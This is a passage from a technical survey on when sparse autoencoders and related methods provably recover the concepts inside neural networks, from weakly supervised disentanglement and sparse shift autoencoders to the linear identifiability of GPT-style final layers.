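A pair of observations can replace $u$. If two pictures of the same chair differ only in width, by 1 unit, their difference is $(1, 0)$ in the true coordinates and about $(0.71, -0.71)$ in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, so both rotated coordinates change. Both also change when a pair differs only in brightness. Single pictures have the same distribution in either coordinate system, but only the true axes keep one coordinate unchanged in every pair. The nonlinear map in the proof of the impossibility theorem also fails this test, because changing one true factor changes both of its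 outputs.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a framework for deciding when weak supervision guarantees disentanglement. It covers labels for some factors, pairs known to share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) requires less supervision. Its generative model draws a set of independent factors, then forms a second set by keeping a random subset $S$ and redrawing the other $k$. A smooth invertible function turns each set into an image. The learner is told how many factors changed, but not which ones.

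Given unlimited pairs, every model of this form that matches their distribution recovers each factor separately, up to order and a one-to-one function of each factor. This requires, among other conditions, that for every factor $i$, two randomly chosen pairs have a positive chance of $i$ being the only factor unchanged in both. If width and viewing angle only ever changed together, any two pairs that left width unchanged would also leave viewing angle unchanged, and a model could mix the two.

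The practical algorithm doesn't need to know $k$. It encodes both images and measures, for each latent, the divergence $\delta_i$ between the two encoder distributions. It then treats latents below the threshold

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i\big)$$

as shared, replaces their two distributions with an average, and trains the decoder to reconstruct both images. The averaging forces a shared latent to take one value for the pair, so information about what changed has to go into the other latents.

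Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five image data sets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled, and they were competitive even with the best unsupervised models selected using labels. Choosing good models without labels had been a major obstacle in the unsupervised experiments, but reconstruction error on the pairs was enough to do it. Setting $\beta = 1$ usually worked best, so the β-VAE's extra pressure towards independence was largely unnecessary with pairs. Results were better when fewer factors changed within a pair. Methods that required the changed factor to be specified got worse when other factors had also changed. The researchers built all the pairs from known factors, so the results don't show how easy it is to find suitable pairs elsewhere.

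### What could play the same part for language models

For text, $u$ could be the language, genre or source of a document. These labels are easy to get, but the identifiable VAE's assumptions fit language-model activations poorly. The model allows no more factors than dimensions, which rules out superposition. It also assumes that each factor has a density, which sparse features lack. Knowing the genre would remove some dependence between features, but "plaintiff" and "defendant" would still tend to occur together within legal documents. Identifying 768 Gaussian factors with changing means and variances would also require 1,537 conditions.

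Paired examples suit language models better, because researchers already write pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. They subtract one prompt's activations from the other's to get a steering vector, which they add to the model's activations to change its behaviour. They have found vectors for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal this way. But they have to choose the concept first and then write prompts that differ in little else.

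Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, relax this requirement. Their pairs can differ in several unknown concepts, provided that some stay the same. If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, the difference between the activations for two texts is

$$\Delta x = \sum_{j \in V} \Delta a_j\, f_j$$

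where $V$ is the set of concepts that vary within at least some pairs. Everything the two texts share cancels. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is trained on these differences instead of on the activations. It has an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$, both linear apart from a bias, and solves

$$\min_{r,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta x - q(r(\Delta x))\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\Delta x)\|_0 \le \beta$$

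The constraint limits the average number of non-zero latents, and so how many concepts the SSAE may use to explain a pair. In practice, training limits the L1 norm of the latents instead.

### Why sparse shifts identify concepts

The guarantee for SSAEs rests on four assumptions:

- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The directions $f_j$ for $j$ in $V$ are linearly independent, so $V$ has at most $d$ members.
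- The shifts span all the varying concepts, so that no combination of concepts always stays fixed.
- For each concept $k$, the pairs that leave $k$ unchanged between them change every other concept. Also, the sizes of the shifts in any set of changing concepts have a continuous joint density.

The first three are enough to recover the true directions up to an invertible linear map, even without the sparsity constraint. The true directions reconstruct every shift exactly, so any optimal solution must do so too. Since the shifts span the whole space, the learned decoder must span the same subspace as the true directions, but its columns can still be mixtures of the true directions.

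Sparsity removes the mixing. Suppose $\beta$ equals the true average number of changed concepts. Because the shifts are continuous, they cancel exactly with probability zero, so a latent that mixes several concepts is almost surely non-zero whenever any of them changes. The linear map is invertible, so we can match each latent to a different concept that it contains. Each latent is then non-zero at least as often as its matched concept changes. The average number of non-zero latents can therefore stay within $\beta$ only if each latent is zero whenever its matched concept stays fixed. But every other concept sometimes changes while the matched one stays fixed, so no latent can contain a concept other than its match. The latents are therefore the true shifts, reordered and rescaled.

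If half the pairs in the tense and sentiment example change only tense and the other half change only sentiment, the true shifts have one non-zero entry per pair. The latents $\Delta a_1 + \Delta a_2$ and $\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2$ are both non-zero in every pair, which breaks the limit. If tense and sentiment always changed together, both descriptions would use two latents, so we could not use sparsity to choose between them. The assumption can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the varying concepts, and it allows the concepts to be correlated.

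The requirement of continuous shifts is more worrying. Joshi and colleagues note that shifts with only finitely many values violate it, and many concepts in language look binary. Suppose two concepts can each shift by +1 or −1, and a share $p$ of pairs changes both while the rest change one. The true description uses $1 + p$ latents on average. A description using the sum and difference of the two concepts needs $2 - p$, because either the sum or the difference is zero whenever both concepts change. When more than half the pairs change both concepts, this wrong description is sparser. Whether this happens in a language model depends on whether a concept that people label as binary also varies in strength in the activations.

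The limit on $V$ also affects which pairs researchers can use. Under superposition, random pairs from broad text could vary more than $d$ features, which the second assumption rules out, although Joshi and colleagues suggest that randomly paired sentences will do. The guarantee is easier to believe for a narrow collection in which most of the model's features never change within a pair. Theorems like this one usually give no error bound for cases where the assumptions fail slightly. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for a different class of models, with noise that depends on the factors.

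### Testing the shift autoencoder

Joshi and colleagues trained SSAEs on final-layer activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models. They used four simple data sets of words with known changes, such as English to French, and four existing data sets of real text. They compared SSAEs with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and with three SAE designs they trained themselves. They also included linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations with concept labels. The table gives MCC with the concept labels on Gemma. For conventional SAEs, it shows only the highest score on each data set.

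| Data set | SSAE | Best conventional SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

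The result for correlated concepts is the best evidence for the theory. Conventional SAEs did much worse there than on the other word data sets, while the SSAE's performance hardly changed. But the word data sets contain only about 100 to 200 samples each. On the four real data sets, the SSAE's lead over the best conventional SAE was often small compared with the variation between runs. For Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies with gender and profession labels, the SSAE's lead was 0.05 and its standard deviation 0.21. The linear probe beat the SSAE on all four real data sets.

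The SSAE also produced better steering vectors in several tests. For example, a vector for changing English to French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects. SAE vectors did no better than simple baselines on this test. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs are better in general, and leave large-scale tests to later work. Mueller and colleagues, whose team includes two of the SSAE's designers, also found the SSAE to be among the best unsupervised methods, but probes did better unless concepts were almost perfectly correlated.

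The experiments also depart from the theorem in other ways. Nobody knows the true average number of changed concepts in real text, so Joshi and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the learning rate by how well runs with different random seeds agreed. This criterion favors reproducible answers, which may still be wrong. They also gave the code as many entries as the activation has, instead of one per varying concept. In a separate test, extra entries lowered MCC substantially but improved steering.

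### SAEs against supervised baselines

If labels help identify concepts, methods that use them should beat SAEs at detecting and steering those concepts. Results from 2025 mostly supported this prediction.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers (probes) on SAE latents and compared them with classifiers trained directly on activations. They chose difficult conditions in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. SAE probes did better on some data sets, but in every condition they did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations. Adding SAE probes to an ensemble of ordinary methods did not consistently improve it. SAEs at first seemed useful for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple baselines turned out to do about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two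 lead researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard enough for a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from training. Ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation, were nearly perfect. They did better than classifiers using a few interpretable latents, which the team had hoped would rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing this and parallel work.

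In *AxBench* (2025), the main benchmark for comparing steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Its data include instructions paired with answers that incorporate a named concept, which give supervised methods direct examples of what to produce.

The probing results are weak evidence that SAEs fail to identify concepts, although Joshi and colleagues take the gap as a sign of this failure. Invertible mixing doesn't harm a linear classifier that can use all the latents, so such a classifier could do worse than a probe on activations simply because the SAE's reconstruction loses information. The harmful-intent test is more relevant because a classifier restricted to a few latents does need concepts to be concentrated in them. But even a correct dictionary could do badly on this test if "harmful intent" is a human category that the model represents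 through many separate features.

### Choosing latents for steering

Steering with an SAE means choosing a latent, and a bad choice can make a usable dictionary look useless. Arad and colleagues, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that produce it in the output. They first use the logit lens to project a latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which shows the tokens it favours. The latent's input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates it. Its output score measures how well the same tokens match the change in the model's output when the latent is turned up.

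Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the target concept. A label based on a latent's top inputs can therefore be accurate but a poor guide to its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models, SAEs on the residual stream, and steering with one latent at a time.

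*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen used their own pipeline to select and label SAE latents, and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional weight matrices. They also found that high sparsity may not be essential for good steering. Their pipeline is supervised because it uses labels to help choose among the directions that the SAE learned without them. The result therefore weakens the case against SAE dictionaries but doesn't show that unsupervised training is enough.

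The choice may also involve more than one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, picking the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour is not the best strategy. SAEs often split one concept over several latents. Latents whose atoms lay close to the direction of a supervised linear probe tended to steer about equally well, so using the probe to add latents to the selection could improve it.

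### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and collected examples for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, which is what the studies with negative results tested, but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. They argue that this distinction reconciles much of the conflicting evidence. Their proposed uses include auditing models for safety or fairness and research in the social and health sciences.

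Probing scores alone don't settle whether SAEs are useful, because an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned can't begin by labelling it. SAEs can also help with discovery despite some errors that would spoil other uses. A latent that mixes two concepts may still lead a researcher to notice one of them, collect labelled examples and test the idea with a probe or an intervention. A missing concept is much harder to deal with, because nothing prompts anyone to look for it. An auditor who finds no latent for deception, for example, can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

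## Explaining networks with autoencoders before language-model SAEs

Researchers were searching trained networks for unlabelled concepts years before they trained SAEs on language models. They fitted a second model to the vectors a trained network produced, then used the parts of that second model to explain the network. Most judged the result by whether people could understand it. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, instead asked when such a method provably recovers the concepts that generated the data.

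### From image patches to TopK

Olshausen and Field (1996) decomposed natural images into learned atoms, which were short edges at various positions and angles. These atoms matched cells in the visual cortex. Researchers had measured the cells independently, so the match was evidence that didn't depend on how well the atoms reconstructed the images.

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the slow search for each input's code with a single matrix multiplication. Their encoder applies TopK to $W^\top x + b$, and the decoder reuses $W$ as its dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces the TopK function to this work. Makhzani and Frey wanted features for classifying handwritten digits and pictures of toys, and their features worked better than those from several other networks.

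They also proved a condition under which the encoder finds the right support. Suppose $x = Wz$ exactly, the atoms have unit length, and $z$ has $k$ positive entries, with $z_1$ the largest and $z_k$ the smallest. Let $\mu$ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two of its atoms. The $k$ largest entries of $W^\top x$ are then the right ones if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

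Interference from the other atoms changes each projection by at most $k\mu z_1$. Projections for active latents therefore stay above $z_k - k\mu z_1$, and those for inactive latents stay below $k\mu z_1$. The condition ensures that these two ranges don't overlap.

Superposition makes this condition very hard to meet. Even the best possible arrangement of 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of about 0.031, so the theorem covers at most 15 active latents, and only if they are equally strong. The simulations by Choi and colleagues used about 60. The encoder may still work when the condition fails, because it is sufficient but not necessary.

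An autoencoder can find the support even when its dictionary is coherent. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9 but only one is ever active at a time, choosing the atom with the larger projection always finds the active one, even though $k\mu$ is 0.9. Makhzani and Frey overlook this when they argue that a trained autoencoder with low error finds the support, so its dictionary must be incoherent.

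Makhzani and Frey's experiments also ran into problems that SAE users still have. On handwritten digits, $k = 100$ gave very local features and smaller values gave longer strokes, so the choice of $k$ affects what counts as a feature. When training started with $k$ as low as 15, some hidden units became tied to groups of inputs early on, and others stopped learning. They called the units that stopped learning "dead" and avoided them by lowering $k$ gradually from 100.

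### Sparse codes for word vectors

Word2vec and GloVe learn one vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Similar words get similar vectors, but people can rarely interpret the individual entries. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to four sets of such vectors. The resulting codes outperformed the original vectors on benchmark tasks by an average of 4.2 points.

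The GloVe codes replaced each word's 300 numbers with 3,000 entries, 91% of them zero. About 270 latents were therefore active per word, nearly as many as the 300 numbers they described. Any 300 linearly independent atoms can reconstruct the vector exactly, so this level of sparsity does little to single out one code.

They tested interpretability with a word-intrusion task. A judge sees the four words that score highest on one latent, plus an intruder that scores low on that latent but high on another. The judge has to pick the intruder. Judges would be right 20% of the time by guessing, but they were right 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones.

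In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. To test this, they merged randomly chosen pairs of words into single invented words and retrained the vectors. With ten pairs, the predicted and learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The similarity was still above 0.7 when they merged 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

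This is good evidence that senses add up linearly, but it doesn't give a way to recover them from the sum. Arora and colleagues point out that a vector can be split in infinitely many ways, even if the weights are known. They therefore made all words share about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word, so that the clothing atom in "tie" also has to help reconstruct words such as "jacket". The five atoms for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom is a mistake, and such mistakes were common in a word's last atom or two.

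They also reran the algorithm from different random starts and found that a large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a very close counterpart in the other. This was an early check of statistical identifiability, although they used it to choose the number of atoms. They discarded about 100 atoms that looked meaningless, which is reasonable for finding word senses, but an explanation of the vectors would have to account for those atoms too.

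### SPINE and the word-intrusion test

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used an autoencoder, which brought the method close to a modern SAE. Their encoder turns a 300-number word vector into 1,000 latents, each limited to values between 0 and 1, and a linear decoder reconstructs the vector. For $N$ words, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_h \max(0,\ \bar{z}_h-\rho)^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_x\sum_h z_h(x)\big(1-z_h(x)\big)$$

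where $z_h(x)$ is the value of latent $h$ for word $x$ and $\bar{z}_h$ is its mean over all words. The middle term penalises latents whose mean exceeds a target $\rho$, which the team set to 0.15. A latent could meet that target by taking the value 0.15 for every word, which wouldn't be sparse at all. The last term prevents this by pushing values towards 0 or 1. The team also added noise to the inputs during training.

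For the human test, they drew 300 latents at random from each sparse dictionary and showed each question to three crowdworkers. The table gives the share of intruders that most of the three identified.

| Starting vectors | Unchanged | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The unchanged vectors scored barely better than guessing, and SPINE's lead is large. But the comparison somewhat favours SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues tuned it on an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgements, while limiting reconstruction error, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity. The older method also scored far below the 71% in its own test, likely in part because that test used only the dimensions with the highest variance. Interpretability scores can therefore depend heavily on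 which latents researchers sample.

A latent can also pass the test without matching a true feature. If one latent adds "animal" and "plural", its top words might be "dogs", "cats", "horses" and "cows", and people could easily spot the intruder. Subramanian and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which a dictionary with one latent per word would be highly interpretable but would not show what words have in common. They found that with 2,000 or more latents, interpretability improved but performance on other tasks fell severely.

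### Concepts in image classifiers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an autoencoder into the classifier itself. The network classifies an image by the distances between the image's code and a set of learned prototypes. The decoder turns each prototype into a picture. We know the network uses the prototypes because they are part of its computation, but the method can't explain an existing classifier trained without them.

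In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) trained an invertible network to translate an existing network's activations into separate groups of numbers for separate concepts. The translation loses no information, so a researcher can edit one group, translate back and see how the original network responds. Invertibility and the Gaussian prior on the translated code do not determine its axes, but pairs of images that share a concept can, as before.

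Other work used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), including *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) and *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023). NMF approximates a matrix of non-negative activations as a product $UV$ of two matrices with no negative entries. The rows of $V$ are concept directions, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each image or part of an image. Because no entries are negative, the concepts' contributions add up and cannot cancel each other.

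That restriction doesn't always give a unique answer. If the true directions are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, every activation is also a non-negative sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so NMF could return the two neurons instead. In two dimensions, the ambiguity disappears if each neuron responds to only one concept and each concept sometimes occurs alone.

### When can concept discovery be identifiable?

Leemann and colleagues begin with an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to rely on the darkness. An explanation that mixed darkness with other concepts could have hidden the cause of the error.

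Let $u$ again stand for the true factors, $g$ for the process that turns them into an image, and $f$ for the trained network up to the layer of interest. Leemann and colleagues assume that the activation is

$$e = f(g(u)) = Du$$

where $D$ is an unknown invertible matrix. The activation therefore has as many dimensions as there are factors. The task is to find a matrix $M$ such that $Me$ equals $u$ up to order and scale.

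Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. It recovers the true factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any invertible matrix $D$ but requires the factors to be independent, with at most one of them Gaussian.

PCA and ICA can both fail when concepts are dependent. Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. PCA returns their sum and difference instead of the concepts, because the sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to unit length. For ICA, suppose darkness equals the strength of the jack-o'-lantern concept plus an independent second source, and neither source is Gaussian. ICA then returns the two sources, which are the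 jack-o'-lantern concept and the part of darkness that concept doesn't account for, but not darkness itself.

Leemann and colleagues therefore replaced assumptions about how factors are distributed with assumptions about how they affect the image. Under *disjoint mechanisms*, a small change in one factor affects different pixels from a small change in any other, though the affected pixels can vary between images. The network must also be a *faithful encoder*, meaning that $f(g(u)) = Du$ and that the output of $f$ stays the same under small changes to the image that no factor could produce.

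Under these assumptions, the gradient of each correctly recovered factor with respect to the pixels is non-zero only where that factor affects the image. The theorem is that if an invertible $M$ gives latents whose gradients don't overlap, even at just one image, then $Me$ equals $u$ up to order and scale. This holds because any other invertible $M$ must put two factors into one latent and at least one of those factors into another, so the gradients of those two latents overlap.

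In a four-pixel image, the true factors might have gradients $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Their sum and difference have gradients $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which overlap everywhere, so we can reject them. The theorem doesn't restrict the distribution of the factors, so they can be correlated or Gaussian.

Disjointness excludes many ordinary cases, such as a bar whose colour and width affect some of the same pixels. A second theorem covers *independent mechanisms*, where the effects of different factors only have to be perpendicular. But the gradients of the sum and difference above are also perpendicular, so this condition alone doesn't rule them out. Suppose that in another image the first factor's gradient doubles to $(2,2,0,0)$ while the second's stays the same. The sum and difference then have gradients $(2,2,1,1)$ and $(2,2,-1,-1)$, which are no longer perpendicular because their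 inner product is 6. The theorem requires two images between which each factor's gradient changes in size by a different ratio. This works much like the two chair catalogues, with gradient sizes in place of variances.

### Experiments with correlated factors

Exact solutions matched the theory's predictions on two artificial image sets. In the first, the factors affected separate pixels but had equal gradient sizes, and only the disjoint method recovered them. In the second, the factors' effects overlapped but were perpendicular and changed by different ratios, and only the independent method recovered the factors.

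The next test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with six factors. Leemann and colleagues trained four kinds of VAE on versions in which one pair of factors was correlated, then applied each method to the VAE's activations. They searched for $M$ by gradient descent and scored the results on uncorrelated images, using a measure of disentanglement that ranges from 0 to 1. These are the mean scores when floor and background colour were correlated:

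| Model | Original axes | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Across the three pairs of factors, the disjoint method scored highest in 11 of 12 cases. It improved on the original axes by up to 29%, although some gains were smaller than the standard errors. Shapes3D meets the assumptions only roughly, so the method can work even when they don't hold exactly.

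The advantage depended on the data. In a classifier trained on uncorrelated factors, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint method 0.37. When the factors were strongly correlated, the disjoint method led by 0.39 to 0.31. On photographs of a robot arm, neither new method gave consistent gains, and one VAE's original axes scored best for every pair of factors. The VAEs reconstructed the arm poorly, so their activations may not have contained the information about the factors.

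The most realistic test used a bird classifier with 512-dimensional activations. Nobody knows the true factors behind bird photographs, so Leemann and colleagues matched each of 30 discovered concepts to whichever of 312 annotated attributes it correlated with most. The average correlation was 0.56 for the disjoint method, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method without guarantees, reached 0.55. Picking the best of 312 attributes raises every score, and a concept can correlate with "primary colour: white" without being one of the factors that generated the images.

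### Which conditions could we check on a language model?

Some of these conditions are measurable on a language model, but the most important ones refer to true factors that nobody can observe.

| Condition | What researchers could check |
|---|---|
| Factors are independent | Dependence between learned latents or labelled concepts, but not between unknown factors |
| Activations are linear in the factors | Linearity for labelled concepts only |
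| There are no more factors than dimensions | Nothing direct, since the number of factors is unknown |
| Factors have disjoint or perpendicular effects on the input | Effects of labelled concepts in controlled sentences |
| The network ignores all other changes | Nothing conclusive without a full list of factors |
| Gradient sizes change by different ratios | The ratios for any proposed set of latents |

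Disjoint effects are implausible for text, because one word often expresses several factors. Changing "was" to "is" alters tense and changing it to "were" can alter number, but both changes affect the same token. Perpendicular effects are more plausible, and a researcher could measure the angle between those two changes in the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input. But the theorems concern infinitesimal changes, and text changes in whole tokens. A language model has gradients with respect to its token embeddings, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text.

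Superposition is a more basic obstacle, because $D$ has no inverse if there are more factors than dimensions.

### What SAEs changed

SAEs drop the requirement that $D$ be invertible and rely on sparsity to choose among codes, so any guarantee has to come from the theory of sparse dictionaries. Faruqui and colleagues had already used overcomplete dictionaries for word vectors, with ten times as many latents as dimensions. The larger change was in the data. SPINE trained on 15,000 words with one vector each, whereas an SAE can train on a new activation for every token in a huge body of text. Dictionaries grew with the data, and the SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3 have millions of latents in total.

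People can't label dictionaries of that size by hand. The SPINE study collected 5,400 answers to test 1,800 dimensions, and at the same rate a million latents would need three million answers. Researchers now have language models write most of the labels, but labels based on top examples have the same weakness as the word-intrusion test.

Several technical problems also carried over to language-model SAEs. Dead latents and the arbitrary choice of $k$ were already problems in 2013. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that the shrinkage researchers pointed out in SAEs in 2024 is a property of L1 penalties that Tibshirani described in 1996. Correlated concepts, which PCA and ICA fail to separate, are at least as common in text as in pictures.

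All these methods also take the network's vectors as given. Carrington, Bharath and Preston questioned this in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019). They pointed out that the training objective determines word embeddings only up to a class of transformations, some of which change how well the embeddings do on evaluation tasks.

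## Whether training fixes a language model's representation up to a linear map

A training objective can leave a language model's vectors partly undetermined, as it does with word embeddings. This matters for SAEs, which can recover true features only if the activations contain them linearly. Researchers have cited two kinds of theorem as reasons to expect that they do. The first kind shows that models with the same predictions have the same final-layer vectors up to an invertible linear map. The second shows that a trained classifier recovers the variables behind its data up to such a map.

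### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the main result about predictions. Let $x$ now stand for the text so far instead of an activation, and let $y$ be a candidate for the next token. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many other language models compute

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

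where $f(x)$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that enters the model's last linear layer, and $g(y)$ is a learned output vector for token $y$. Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives every token the same probability after every text. For any two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$, the ratio $p(y_A \mid x)/p(y_B \mid x)$ is then the same in both models. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

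$$\big(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)\big)^\top f'(x)$$

Now choose $d$ pairs of tokens. Write the $d$ differences between output vectors as the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The $d$ equations become

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$$

If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

The same token pairs can be used for every text, so one matrix $A$ relates the two models everywhere. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on $L$ and $L'$ the diversity condition. It requires at least $d+1$ possible outputs whose vectors don't all lie in one hyperplane. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has far more than the 769 outputs required.

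We can't strengthen the conclusion without further assumptions. Suppose the final layer of one model represents tense as $u_1$ and sentiment as $u_2$, so that $f(x) = (u_1, u_2)$, and three tokens have output vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. A second model could have $f'(x) = (u_1+u_2,\ u_1-u_2)$ with output vectors $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(0,0)$. Both models give the three tokens scores of $u_1$, $u_2$ and 0 before normalisation, so their predictions are identical. More generally, replacing $f$ by $Bf$ and $g$ by $(B^{-1})^\top g$ leaves the predictions unchanged for any invertible $B$. A penalty on the size of the output vectors would rule out some choices of $B$, but not rotations.

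The theorem therefore does not determine the axes, which we want an SAE to choose. It also guarantees only statistical identifiability, so both models could represent some property of the text badly.

### What equivalent models have in common

An invertible linear map preserves some properties of a representation and changes others. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds in all next-token predictors with the same output distribution or in none of them. For models that satisfy the diversity condition, we can work out several cases from $f = Af'$.

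| Property of one model's final layer | Do all equivalent models share it? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read off a concept | Yes |
| The step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "jump" to "jumped" | Yes |
| Each vector is a sum of a few feature directions with given strengths | Yes |
| Two feature directions are perpendicular | No |
| One feature direction is longer than another | No |
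| A single coordinate stands for one concept | No |

The third row helps SAEs, because a sparse description of one model gives an equally sparse description of the other. If $f'(x) = \sum_j a_j f'_j$, then $f(x) = \sum_j a_j (A f'_j)$, so the strengths are the same and only the directions change.

But an SAE may not find that description equally easily in both. For example, if $A$ sends the perpendicular feature directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, their coherence rises from 0 to 0.8, which makes it much harder for a simple encoder to tell the features apart. The map also changes the weight of reconstruction errors. If $A$ stretches one direction tenfold, an error in that direction adds a hundred times as much to the SAE's squared error. SAEs trained on two language models with identical behaviour could therefore learn different dictionaries, even if every true feature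 has a direction in both models.

Marconato and colleagues also extend the result to models whose representations have different numbers of dimensions, as Nelson and colleagues explain in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. For these models, the linear relation holds on a subspace. The restriction makes sense because any part of $f(x)$ perpendicular to all the differences between output vectors has no effect on any probability ratio, so the predictions can't determine it.

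### How closely do real models agree?

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They took vectors from the final layer and three earlier layers, reduced each set to between 16 and 768 principal components, and searched for linear maps that maximized the correlation between each pair of models' vectors. The final layers correlated much more strongly than the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, although the four models don't make identical predictions and three of them have more than 768 dimensions. In separate experiments with an image model, agreement rose with more training data and larger networks.

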